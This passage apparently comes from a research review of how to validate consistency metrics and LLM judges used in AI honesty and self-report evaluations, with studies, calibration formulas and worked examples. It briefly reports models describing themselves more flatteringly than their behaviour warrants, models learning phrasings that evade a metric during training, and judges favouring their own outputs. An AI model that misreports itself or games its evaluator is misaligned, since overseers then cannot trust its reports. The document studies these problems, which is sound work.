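For three of the four models, the negative characters got the higher C score despite having more contradictions. Jun and Lee attribute this to the models overemphasizing negative traits, which produced more matches as well as more conflicts. GPT-4o, used as an LLM judge, rated the positive characters as more consistent for all four models. Jun and Lee noticed the problem with adding up the verdicts, so they also report the share of contradictions.

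An evaluator could apply the C score to an AI's statements about itself by replacing the persona with a list of facts from the AI's documentation. A model that keeps reciting its documentation but occasionally contradicts it could then outscore a model that never contradicts its documentation.

### LLM judges and consistency as a training reward

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the classifier with an LLM judge. They wanted language models to play patients, students and chat partners without losing their character, as when a simulated patient with depression turns cheerful after a single reply. They expected trained classifiers to miss subtle contradictions, while an LLM could use the context. Their judge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, computes three scores:

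- Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of lines that fit the persona description.
- Line-to-line consistency compares each line with every earlier line by the same character. One conflict is enough to mark the line as inconsistent.
- Q&A consistency uses questions about the persona. The judge compares the answers that follow from the description with those that follow from the conversation so far.

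Line-to-line consistency is more prone to false alarms in long conversations because the judge compares each line with every earlier one. If the judge made independent errors in 1% of comparisons, it would mark a consistent thirtieth line as inconsistent about 25% of the time.

Thirty annotators rated snippets of dialogue to check the judge. The paper's tables give an average Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for several raters) of 0.552 between the judge and people and 0.303 among people, but its text gives 0.400 and 0.063. In both sets of figures, the judge agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. Abdulhai and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge is more reliable than human raters, but a judge whose verdicts fall near the middle of varied opinions will also agree with most individuals better than they agree with each other. If the 0.063 figure is right, the annotators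 had almost no shared standard against which to check the judge.

Abdulhai and colleagues then used prompt-to-line consistency as a reward to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The score rose by 58.5% in open conversation, 37.6% in mental health dialogues and 20.6% in lessons. The training was meant to raise this same score, and gains measured that way can be mostly illusory, as they were when Nie and colleagues selected replies with their DECODE detector. Human reviews of ten dialogues from the trained model supported the improvement, but ten is a small sample.

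They also acknowledge that the reward may penalize justified changes. For example, a patient whose persona is described as "depressed" can feel better after good advice without being inconsistent. The same reward would be worse for a model's statements about itself, because it would teach the model to repeat its description of itself whether or not it is true.

### Explicit rules for what counts as a conflict

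Kim, Im and colleagues (2026), in *PICON*, tested character-playing systems by interrogating them. Each interview has ten questions about basics such as age and job, then 40 follow-up questions that build on earlier answers, and finally the ten basic questions again. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares each reply with everything the character said before. Its instructions spell out what a conflict is:

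- A reply conflicts with earlier ones if it gives the same attribute an incompatible value, such as "I am 30" after "I am 40", or if the statements cannot all be true. A reply can also contradict itself.
- Refusing to answer, expressing uncertainty and not knowing something are not conflicts.
- If a statement has one reading that conflicts and one that doesn't, the judge must choose the one that doesn't.
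- Explicit statements count for more than implications. For example, "I don't drive my car" does not prove that the speaker owns a car.
- An old conflict does not count again unless the current reply repeats it.

The rule about uncertainty protects hedged answers, which many metrics score badly. The charitable rule would probably make the judge accept the two statements about links as consistent, because they have several harmless readings. This reduces false contradictions, but the judge will also miss real ones whenever it can find a harmless reading.

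Comparing each reply with the whole history also catches contradictions that don't appear in any single pair of replies. One character named a spouse, later said that this person had died in 2004, and then gave 2018 as the date on the marriage certificate. These statements are inconsistent only when all three are taken together. A metric that only compares pairs would miss this even if it judged every pair correctly.

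The systems under test included the model from the persona-training study. In PICon it had a non-contradiction rate of 0.96, slightly better than the 0.94 of 63 human participants. But it gave a substantive answer in only 20% of turns, compared with 86% for people, and only 14% of its basic answers matched when the judge compared them with the repeat. PICon's main score for internal consistency combines the non-contradiction rate S₁ with the share of substantive answers S₂:

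IC = 2 × S₁ × S₂ / (S₁ + S₂)

The score is a harmonic mean, so it is low if either part is low. The persona-trained model averaged 0.31 and people averaged 0.90. The comparison with other systems is less fair, because five of them ran on the much stronger Gemini 3 Flash and the interrogation was quite different from the conversations in the persona-trained model's training.

Five of the eight systems had a higher non-contradiction rate than people did, although the people were describing real lives. All five also gave fewer substantive answers, which makes contradictions easier to avoid. People lost points on the repeated questions partly because the judge marked replies such as "I already answered that" as inconsistent.

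Kim and colleagues chose the judge by comparing 13 models with five annotators on 200 turns. They measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, a statistic similar to Cohen's kappa but better suited to rare categories. Agreement was 0.885 among the annotators and 0.829 between them and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These values are high, but they don't show how many real conflicts the judge finds, because AC1 can be high when conflicts are rare even if the judge misses them all. If 5% of turns contained a conflict, a judge that never reported any would have an AC1 of 0.95 and a Cohen's kappa of 0.

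PICon's rules would be a good starting point for an honesty evaluation, but the results don't carry over directly. A chatbot that plays a retired librarian without contradicting itself is consistent about a fictional person. Kim and colleagues also exclude preferences, values and personality, because people often hold attitudes that seem to conflict. Honesty evaluators often want to ask AI systems about these topics.

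### The Lita audit

Ikeda and Ishikawa's *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) comes closer to studying AI self-reports. They audited Lita, a companion agent they had built, which chatted in Japanese with nine of their colleagues for about a month. One researcher's pilot account also took part. One of Lita's memory stores held first-person notes on what Lita had "noticed" about itself, and another held observations about each user.

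The program was supposed to compare each new note with the stored ones. A match would raise the stored note's confidence by 0.1, and a contradiction would lower it by 0.15. To find related notes, the program split each text at the spaces and looked for at least three shared words. Japanese does not put spaces between words, so the program treated each note as one long word, and no pair could share three. None of the 1,225 pairs among the final 50 self-descriptive notes shared any words.

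After Lita's memory had 184 notes about Lita and 402 about users, every confidence value was still at its starting 0.3, and the memory had never flagged a contradiction. Judged by the number of flagged contradictions, Lita would have seemed perfectly consistent.

The fault wasn't apparent in the conversations, and the researchers found it only about four months after the deployment ended. Users rated Lita's memory of past conversations above the midpoint of the scale, which was reasonable because a separate store for facts worked properly. They rated its understanding of their interests as middling, although the store behind it had discarded 73.6% of its observations. Only one of the nine users agreed that Lita was changing and growing through its conversations.

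To see what a working comparison would have done, Ikeda and Ishikawa replayed the history of Lita's notes about itself with GPT-4o as a judge. The judge decided whether a second note was redundant, meaning that it added nothing about the agent beyond the first. Two people then labelled 100 of the pairs independently, using the judge's own instructions. One marked 36 pairs as redundant and the other marked 24, but they agreed on only nine of these. They also agreed that 49 pairs were not redundant, which makes 58% agreement in total. If both had assigned their labels at random, the expected agreement would be 0.36 × 0.24 + 0.64 × 0.76 = 57.3%, so

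κ = (0.580 − 0.573) / (1 − 0.573) = 0.02

The two people therefore agreed no better than chance. On the 58 pairs where their labels matched, they agreed with 7 of the judge's 17 positive verdicts (41%) and 39 of its 41 negative ones (95%). The 41% is weak evidence against the judge, because two people who agree only at chance level are a poor standard. The judge agreed better with each of them (kappas of 0.28 and 0.29) than they did with each other.

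The judge's verdicts also depended heavily on how its prompt was worded. Of the 15 most similar pairs, it called all 15 redundant under one phrasing of the question, one under another and six under a third. When the researchers translated the prompt into English and ran it on the same 398 pairs, the share of positives fell from 5.8% to 0.3%, or from about 23 pairs to one. An evaluator who saw the results from only one version would have had no sign that they depended on the wording.

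These choices changed the main result. By the judge's verdicts, the program would have merged 25.5% of Lita's notes about itself into earlier ones. Correcting for the judge's errors raised the estimate to 37.5% with the two people's shared labels, 52.2% with one person's labels alone, and 63.0% with the other's. The estimates rose even though most of the judge's positives looked wrong. The judge had rejected 93% of all pairs, so a small share of misses among those outweighed its false positives.

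The audit tested redundancy rather than contradiction, and people may agree more easily on contradictions, as PICon's annotators apparently did. It also covered only one small deployment, with one model and one language, and both people who labelled the pairs also wrote the paper. The result is most relevant to semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning and so also requires deciding whether one text adds anything to another.

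### Self-descriptions that would fit any assistant

Even a perfectly scored set of consistent self-reports might not describe the model that produced them. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this by asking models to predict their own behaviour. They used nine evaluations of traits such as sycophancy, bias and lying under pressure, and 12 model set-ups from six laboratories. For each evaluation, they measured how a model behaved under various conditions and correlated these rates with its predictions:

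| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model about "capable AI agents in general", with the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models about themselves, with the same questions | 0.35 |
| Average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

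Asking the model about itself produced no better predictions than asking it about AI agents in general. The frontier models were better at predicting how assistants tend to behave, but not at identifying how they themselves differed. Asking about "you" clearly made the answers more flattering. Models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviours to be 0.15 lower than those of a generic agent.

Blandfort and Pawar found that the predictions were reliable when they compared one half of the data with the other, so noise in the answers doesn't explain the weak correlations. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, predicted that it would abandon a correct answer under pushback 0% of the time in every school subject. A consistency metric would give these predictions a perfect score, although the model did abandon correct answers, more often in some subjects than in others.

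In some of the evaluations, models differed little from one another. They largely agreed on which subjects were hard, for instance, so a generic prediction was nearly the best possible. Models differed much more in the evaluations of agents that use tools, but the prompt showed only the opening of a long interaction, which makes prediction difficult for anyone.

Models can sometimes report accurately on what they have learned. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to make choices for 100 fictional characters. Each character had hidden preferences, such as how much the price and noise of a washing machine matter. The researchers never trained the model to describe these preferences. Early in training, its choices already followed them well (a correlation of 0.82), but the preferences it stated had a correlation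 of only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

The early and late versions made similar choices, but only the late one described them well. Atkinson and colleagues found this by comparing statements with choices, whereas a consistency metric compares statements only with each other. They also looked inside pairs of such models and found that accurate reporters used more similar parts of the network for choosing and reporting than inaccurate ones did. This suggests that the accurate models' reports came from the same source as their choices. However, the setting is narrow, and smaller Qwen3 models never became accurate reporters when the researchers trained all the models' layers.

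### Questions that change the answer

Self-reports about consciousness depend heavily on the prompt. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) instructed models to focus on their own processing and then asked about their experience. Gemini 2.0 Flash described "a faint hum of cognitive activity" under these instructions but denied having any direct experience under the control prompt.

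Two evaluators who format the same question differently can reach different conclusions about how consistent a model is. In Šekrst's study, an OLMo model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 samples and affirmed it in two. When the prompt also asked for one word and no hedging, the model denied it 15 times, affirmed it nine times and gave one other reply. The added instruction contained no hint about which answer was right. Yet the share of answer pairs that contradict each other tripled, from 15% (2 × 23 = 46 of 300 pairs) to 45% (9 × 15 = 135 of 300).

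Šekrst traced the denials to the training text. The phrase "as an AI language model" was absent from an older collection of pretraining text and appeared 0.28 times per billion tokens in a newer one, but more than 2,000 times per billion tokens in the example dialogues used for fine-tuning. A model that has learned a stock denial can repeat it consistently without drawing on any information about its own state, and Šekrst notes that the same is true of a trained affirmation. The models studied are tiny by current standards, and a frontier model might be less sensitive to format.

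Embedding scores add another difficulty. In *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions*, Balani and Panda (2026) used Berg and colleagues' instructions with a Gemini model and collected 30 answers to each of 12 questions. They used another prompt to reduce each answer to a short claim with a reason or method, then measured instability as one minus the average cosine similarity between the claims' embeddings. Instability averaged 0.343 for questions about the model's experience, 0.192 for philosophical questions such as whether free will exists, and 0.105 for questions with a checkable answer.

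The higher figure for experience does not show that the model contradicted itself more. The model answered a question about a piece of code correctly all 30 times, but the instability of those answers was 0.187, slightly higher than the 0.181 for free will. Different explanations of the same correct answer were apparently enough to produce this score. Balani and Panda acknowledge that cosine similarity is poor at separating a paraphrase from a change of position, and they did not compare the scores with human judgments. They also gave the instructions about self-focus only before the questions on experience, so the instructions could have caused the difference.

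Asking for a number instead of a sentence removes the need to compare texts, but the question may still affect the result. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, had eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were. They also trained probes, simple measures of a model's internal activity, to track the same four states during a conversation. The rating question shifted the probe readings considerably, and so did an unrelated question about the length of the last reply.

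Even where ratings and probes were clearly related, the probe reading before the question explained only 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, while the reading just after it explained 13.6%. The probes may miss important aspects of these states. But if the question helps create the state that the model reports, asking it repeatedly could produce ratings that agree with each other but are poor evidence of the model's state before the question.

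## Checks a metric should pass before an alignment evaluation relies on it

A consistency metric's accuracy depends heavily on the text it compares, so a good score on a public benchmark is weak evidence that it will work in a particular honesty evaluation. Evaluators have to test the metric on answers from their own evaluation, and there is no settled standard for doing so. The US standards agency NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, whose comment period closed in March 2026, that consistent practices for AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

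The eight checks below combine tested practice with proposals. Most of the tests involved LLM judges that grade answers as right or wrong, and little of the evidence concerns statements models make about themselves.

| Check | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. Define contradiction in writing | Tested in PICon's interviews |
| 2. Show that people can apply the definition | Common practice in annotation |
| 3. Label the evaluation's own pairs, flagged and unflagged | Tested on graded answers |
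| 4. Estimate sensitivity and specificity for each model | Tested in simulations and on graded answers |
| 5. Run controlled pairs | Tested, except for pairs with changed circumstances |
| 6. Hide one of the two answers | Tested on NLI datasets, a proposal for LLM judges |
| 7. Vary threshold, prompt and language | Tested on several kinds of judge |
| 8. Keep an "uncertain" label | Tested on ratings such as toxicity |

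### A written definition that people can apply

The definition of a contradiction should settle the cases that metrics and people classify differently, such as whether "I'm not sure" conflicts with "yes", whether "I don't normally keep conversations" conflicts with "I never keep conversations", and whether two answers conflict if the assistant had different tools in each conversation. An evaluation of memory claims might count two answers as contradictory if they cannot both be true of the same assistant, with the same settings, at the same time, and never count an expression of doubt as a contradiction. Another evaluator could reasonably choose a different rule, but the metric and the people who check it must use the same one.

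At least two people should then apply the definition to the same pairs independently, without seeing the metric's results. If they agree no better than chance, as happened with Lita's notes, their labels can't show whether a metric is accurate.

Training the raters helps. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025), annotators studied model examples and then had to reach 80% accuracy on a pilot of 350 tasks before the real work began. They agreed closely on whether answers matched a reference, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79.

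Raw agreement is misleading when contradictions are rare. Two people who each flag a random 2% of pairs will agree on 96% of them, almost always because neither flagged the pair. Chance-corrected measures can have the opposite problem, with low scores even when annotators usually agree. In *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), a study of quality ratings, all three annotators agreed 81% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha averaged only 0.28 because the ratings were so lopsided. An evaluator should report both raw and chance-corrected agreement, and include enough likely contradictions in the trial to see whether people agree on those.

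### Labels for flagged and unflagged pairs

Next, the raters label a sample of pairs from the evaluation itself. If they read only the flagged pairs, as the reviewer in the privacy-policy pilot did, they learn how many flags are correct but not how many contradictions the metric missed.

High overall accuracy can hide such misses. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models check feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with exactly those two rates would still be right 91% of the time.

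An evaluator can label flagged pairs at a higher rate than unflagged ones, because the flagged pairs contain more contradictions, but must then weight the results. Suppose a metric flags 650 of 10,000 pairs. People label 325 of the flagged pairs and find 80 contradictions. They also label 500 of the 9,350 unflagged pairs and find two. Each labelled flagged pair represents two pairs, and each labelled unflagged pair represents 18.7, so

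sensitivity = (80 × 2) / (80 × 2 + 2 × 18.7) = 160 / 197.4 = 0.81

Without the weights, the calculation would be 80 / 82, and the metric would seem to catch 98% of contradictions. The weighted figure is uncertain because it depends on just two missed contradictions. If the raters had found four, the estimate would be 0.68.

### From flags to a true rate

An evaluator who has the metric's sensitivity and specificity can use them to correct the reported contradiction rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

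Let θ be the true share of contradictory pairs. A flag is either a contradiction that the metric caught or a compatible pair that it flagged by mistake, so

flagged rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives

flagged rate = θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + 1 − specificity

and solving for θ gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

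Suppose 2% of Model A's 10,000 pairs are contradictions, and the metric has a sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.95. It flags 160 of the 200 contradictions and 490 of the 9,800 compatible pairs. That makes 650 flagged pairs, so the raw contradiction rate is 6.5%, more than three times the true rate. The correction gives (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.015 / 0.75 = 2%.

With this metric, the raw rate is higher than the true rate when fewer than 20% of pairs are contradictions, and lower when more are. Comparing raw rates therefore tends to make very consistent and very inconsistent models look more alike than they are.

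The formula works only if the metric flags contradictions more often than compatible pairs. Otherwise the denominator is zero or negative, and the flags provide no usable evidence of contradiction.

### The confidence interval

The corrected rate is uncertain because the evaluator knows the flagged rate, the sensitivity and the specificity only from samples. Lee and colleagues combine these three sources of uncertainty:

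variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + θ² × se(1 − se)/m₁] / (se + sp − 1)²

Here p is the fraction of the n pairs that are flagged, se and sp are sensitivity and specificity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of pairs that people have labelled compatible and contradictory. The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of its variance. Lee and colleagues also adjust the estimates slightly for small samples and truncate values to the range 0 to 1.

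For Model A, with 200 compatible and 100 contradictory pairs labelled, the interval is 2% plus or minus 4.0 percentage points, so it includes zero. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate. Labelling 2,000 compatible pairs instead of 200 would narrow the interval to plus or minus 1.4 points. Labelling more contradictory pairs would barely help, because the formula multiplies their term by θ², which is 0.0004.

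Ignoring these errors is worse. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, intervals based on raw verdicts almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. On human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, the corrected intervals contained the true value in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

An evaluator who has to label pairs anyway might do better without the formula. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare it with prediction-powered inference (PPI), which starts from the flagged rate and corrects it by the average gap between the metric's verdicts and people's. A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human labels instead:

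estimate = labelled rate + λ × (flagged rate in the unlabelled pairs − flagged rate in the labelled pairs)

The weight λ depends on how well the flags predict the human labels, and would be about 0.22 for Model A. If the metric is useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies on the human labels alone. The table applies the published variance formulas to Model A, assuming people label 1,000 additional pairs chosen at random.

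| Method | 95% interval around 2% |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ± 0.9 points |
| Correction formula | ± 2.0 points |
| PPI | ± 1.5 points |
| PPI++ | ± 0.8 points |

Even with 10,000 automatic verdicts, the correction formula does worse than the 1,000 human labels alone. Lee and colleagues also found this problem with real judges. On the chatbot votes, none of the seven judges was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to have a lower variance than human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

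The formula's one advantage over PPI is that it works even when the calibration sample has a different share of contradictions than the data being evaluated. An evaluator can therefore add extra contradictions to the sample, or reuse the labels on a later batch from the same model. PPI and PPI++ are generally biased when the shares differ. For a single estimate from a random sample, PPI++ is the better choice.

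### Separate calibration for each model

The correction formula assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and they may not when the model changes. Suppose Model B also contradicts itself in 2% of pairs but hedges more, and the metric's specificity on its text is 0.90. The metric again catches 160 contradictions but wrongly flags 980 compatible pairs, for a total of 1,140. An evaluator who reuses Model A's specificity gets

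(0.114 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.064 / 0.75 = 8.5%

With Model B's own specificity, the result is 0.014 / 0.70 = 2%. So two equally consistent models would appear to differ by a factor of four, and the corrected figures would look more trustworthy than the raw ones.

This failure also occurs in practice. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had LLM judges grade two models' answers to biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

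Fiedler recommends checking Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 and is the denominator of the correction. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. As the judge, Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's biology answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Correcting each model's score with the judge's error rates on its answers removed the false certainty, but the interval for the gap ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the gap at 14.9 points.

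A correction can be wrong even when these diagnostics look reassuring. On maths questions, the same judge's J was 0.40 for one model and 0.52 for the other, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, although the two models were practically tied. Fiedler therefore treats J and its difference between models as warning signs, not as proof that the correction is reliable.

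Sharing a judge's calibration across models sometimes works. Jain and colleagues estimated each judge's error rates from human-labelled outputs of five models, and their largest error in estimating a model's share of valid feedback was 1.2 percentage points, but all the models did the same narrow task. Judges can also favour particular models for reasons other than style or task. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own outputs, and those of related models, higher than outputs that people had rated equally good.

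Calibrating the metric separately for each type of answer could reduce the labelling needed. If its specificity is 0.95 on plain answers and 0.80 on hedged ones, its overall specificity will be 0.90 for a model that hedges in a third of its pairs. An evaluator could label plain and hedged pairs separately and apply the matching rates to each. Lee and colleagues suggest this approach for short and long answers, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version of its estimator for judges whose accuracy varies across kinds of output. Sharing the rates across models is safe only if the evaluator has identified the differences between answers that affect the metric's accuracy.

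### Controlled pairs

Random samples contain few examples of any particular construction, so an evaluator should also write some. The pairs below suit an evaluation of memory claims.

| Feature | One answer | Other answer | Contradiction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "I keep notes between chats." | "I don't keep notes between chats." | Yes |
| Harmless negation | "I delete my notes after each chat." | "I don't keep notes between chats." | No |
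| Hedge | "I don't keep notes between chats." | "As far as I know, I don't keep notes between chats." | No |
| Paraphrase | "I don't keep notes between chats." | "Each chat starts from a blank page." | No |
| Changed circumstances | "I don't keep notes between chats." | "I keep notes between chats", after the user switches memory on | No |

A metric that receives only the two sentences will fail the last row, so the evaluator has to remove such pairs before scoring or give the judge the log.

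*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) offers a test of whether changed answers follow evidence when beliefs are expressed as probabilities. A rational reasoner's current belief shouldn't predict how that belief will change next. If a model's beliefs of 0.8 tend to rise and its beliefs of 0.2 tend to fall, it is probably entrenching its views instead of following evidence. The test averages over many questions, so it can't show whether a particular change was justified.

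*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested four LLM judges on altered responses from four benchmarks. Some alterations reversed the correct verdict, and others changed only the wording, length or layout. No judge was reliable on all the benchmarks. On two of the three benchmarks with formatting tests, the judges scored lowest, on average, on those tests, which changed only blank lines, spaces or indentation.

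The results for individual judges are less certain, because each test had only 10 to 16 items. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 handled 11 of 16 transcripts with planted violations correctly, while the other three judges each handled 14 correctly. A judge that passes 10 out of 10 items could still have an error rate of 26%, and one that passes 50 out of 50 could still have an error rate of 6%. An evaluator should write at least 50 pairs of each type and have a person read them, since Dev and colleagues had to edit 14 of their 16 machine-written violations.

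### Hiding one of the two answers

A contradiction is a relation between two answers, so a metric that detects contradictions should depend on both. Hypothesis-only baselines test whether the labels in NLI datasets can be predicted from one sentence alone, and the same idea can test a metric. The evaluator collects equal numbers of flagged and unflagged pairs and trains a simple classifier to predict, from only one answer in each pair, whether the metric flagged the pair.

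A classifier that sees only one answer from each pair can predict a consistency metric's verdicts well even when the metric is sound. If a model answers "no" nine times and "yes" once, for example, every pair containing the "yes" is a real contradiction, so the classifier can predict it from that word alone. The evaluator should also train the classifier to predict human labels for the same pairs. If it predicts the metric's verdicts much better than the human labels, those verdicts probably depend on something in the single answer, such as its length or a word like "never".

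The random-pair control from *RECOM* is also useful here. When the evaluator combines answers to unrelated questions, the metric should report almost no contradictions.

### Varying the threshold, prompt and language

A result that depends on one threshold or one wording of the judge's prompt is fragile. The evaluator should choose the threshold on one half of the labelled pairs, measure accuracy on the other half, and report how the results change at nearby thresholds. For an LLM judge, the evaluator should also report how the results change across several wordings of the prompt and both orders of the two answers. An evaluation that covers several languages needs labelled pairs in each one. In the Lita audit, translating the prompt alone removed nearly all positive verdicts.

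Haldar and Hockenmaier found in *Rating Roulette* that LLM judges often gave the same text different scores on repeated runs, and that in the worst cases the scores were almost arbitrary. Four judges tested in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) were generally quite sensitive to formatting, but to very different degrees, so a robustness test of one judge doesn't carry over to another.

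A metric should also be checked for how it handles missing verdicts. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) audits whether a program could read each judge's verdict and what the program did when it could not. This can matter more than the choice of judge. In the study by Jain and colleagues, 9.7% of verdicts were missing or unreadable, and a majority vote of 14 judges was off by up to 14.8 percentage points. After repairs reduced the missing share to 3.5%, the largest error was 4.8 points. A consistency metric that counts unreadable verdicts as "no contradiction" will make a model look more consistent than it is.

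### An "uncertain" label

Some pairs have no single right label, and forcing raters to choose hides this. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) points out that a rater who finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable still has to pick one. People and LLM judges may pick differently, for example if people usually say "no" when in doubt and the judge says "yes". The judge then looks inaccurate even though both it and the people would accept either answer. A judge can also look accurate because it matches people's forced choices for the wrong reasons.

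*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* proposes adding a "maybe" option or letting raters select every reasonable answer. In the study's simulations, one rating per item with a "maybe" option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it. The final version covers 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges chosen with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with ratings that allowed several answers.

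In a consistency evaluation, "uncertain" should mean that the rater can't tell whether the answers conflict. It shouldn't apply to every answer that expresses doubt, since "I'm not sure" can be clearly compatible with another answer. Uncertain labels turn the final rate into a range. If people label 20 of 1,000 random pairs as contradictions and 30 as uncertain, the contradiction rate is between 2% and 5%, before accounting for sampling error. Lee and colleagues extend their correction to more than two labels, but this requires enough examples of each label to estimate how often the judge confuses it with each of the others.

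### Two published validations

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, evaluated 24 models on 904 scenarios about honesty, safety and related behaviour, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. To validate the judge, they had 50 people rate 50 of the conversations on the same five-point scale, with five raters per conversation. The raters agreed fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73), and their average scores correlated with the judge's at 0.84.

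This is more validation than many evaluations report, and the sample rightly included 30 conversations that the judge had scored as borderline or just above. But when Petrova and Burden sorted the scores into pass, borderline and fail, the judge agreed with people on only 70% of conversations. People disagreed with each other most on the borderline ones.

The judge and the raters agreed least on reasons. The judge's selections from each scenario's list of specific bad behaviours barely matched those of the majority of raters, with an F1 score of 0.11, compared with 0.69 for good behaviours. The judge's overall scores are therefore more trustworthy than its account of what a model did wrong.

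The sample is also too small to calibrate the judge separately for 24 models, since it would provide only about two conversations for each. Separate calibration matters here because Claude models took first, second and fourth place under a Claude judge. However, Petrova and Burden looked for favouritism and found a negligible amount.

Han and colleagues' validation sets a stricter standard for agreement. They compared 54 LLM judges with three human annotators on 1,994 answers, in two steps:

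1. The judge's scores must correlate with the average human score at 0.80 or more. Thirty-six judges passed.
2. The judge joins the three people as a fourth rater, and the researchers compute Cohen's kappa for each pair of raters. They then calculate z = (κ − μ) / σ, where κ is the judge's average kappa with the people, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the kappas among the people. A judge counts as human-like if z is between −1 and 1.

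Twenty-three judges were human-like, and another four agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. The second step is necessary because constant bias doesn't affect correlation. A judge that always scores 0.3 points too low can correlate almost perfectly with people yet rarely give the same score.

The z-score is less precise than it looks because three people give only three human kappas, which is too few to estimate σ well. The published scores suggest that σ was only about 0.02, so a tiny change in kappa can move a judge across the threshold.

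Kappa also depends on the proportion of contradictions in the sample. The metric from the Model A example, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, would have a kappa of 0.75 if half the pairs were contradictions, but only 0.36 if 2% were. An evaluator who relies on a kappa from a balanced test set will therefore expect a much higher kappa than they get when contradictions are rare. Sensitivity and specificity don't change with the proportion of contradictions in this way, so they are more useful to report.

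### Requirements for different uses

How much checking a metric needs depends on what the evaluator wants to claim.

| Use | Requirement | What the evaluator can report |
|---|---|---|
| Finding cases for human review | A written definition and a look at some unflagged pairs | Contradictions that a person has confirmed |
| Comparing models | All eight checks, with sensitivity and specificity for each model | A difference with its confidence interval |
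| Reporting a rate | The same, plus a random sample large enough for a narrow interval | A rate with its interval and the share of uncertain pairs |
| Training on the score | The same, repeated on new outputs as training proceeds | Human-labelled rates before and after |

Finding cases is the easiest use because a person corrects the false alarms. For Model A, a reviewer would read 650 pairs instead of 10,000 and find 160 of the 200 contradictions, or about one in every four pairs read. The metric saves a lot of reading even though its raw rate is about three times too high. But the reviewer can't conclude that the remaining pairs are consistent, since they include the other 40 contradictions.

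Raw flags can rank two models correctly if the metric has the same error rates on both. The difference between their flagged rates is then J times the true difference, so it is too small but has the right sign. The evaluator can confirm that the error rates match only by labelling pairs from each model, and Fiedler's biology result shows how wrong a comparison can be without those labels.

A metric needs the most checking when a model is trained on its score, because training changes the text being scored. The model can learn phrasings that the metric doesn't flag, which lowers the metric's sensitivity, so the original calibration no longer applies. People therefore have to label new outputs as training proceeds, and their labels should not be used in the reward.

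### Objections to the cost and the labels

The most practical objection is the time labelling takes. Jain and colleagues needed about 200 person-hours to label the feedback from five models. Pairs of short answers are quicker to label. If two people each spend 30 seconds on each of 1,000 pairs, the total is about 17 hours per model. That is feasible for comparing two or three models but not for a leaderboard of 50. An evaluator with less time can restrict answers to yes or no, which a program can compare without a judge, or use the metric only to find cases to examine.

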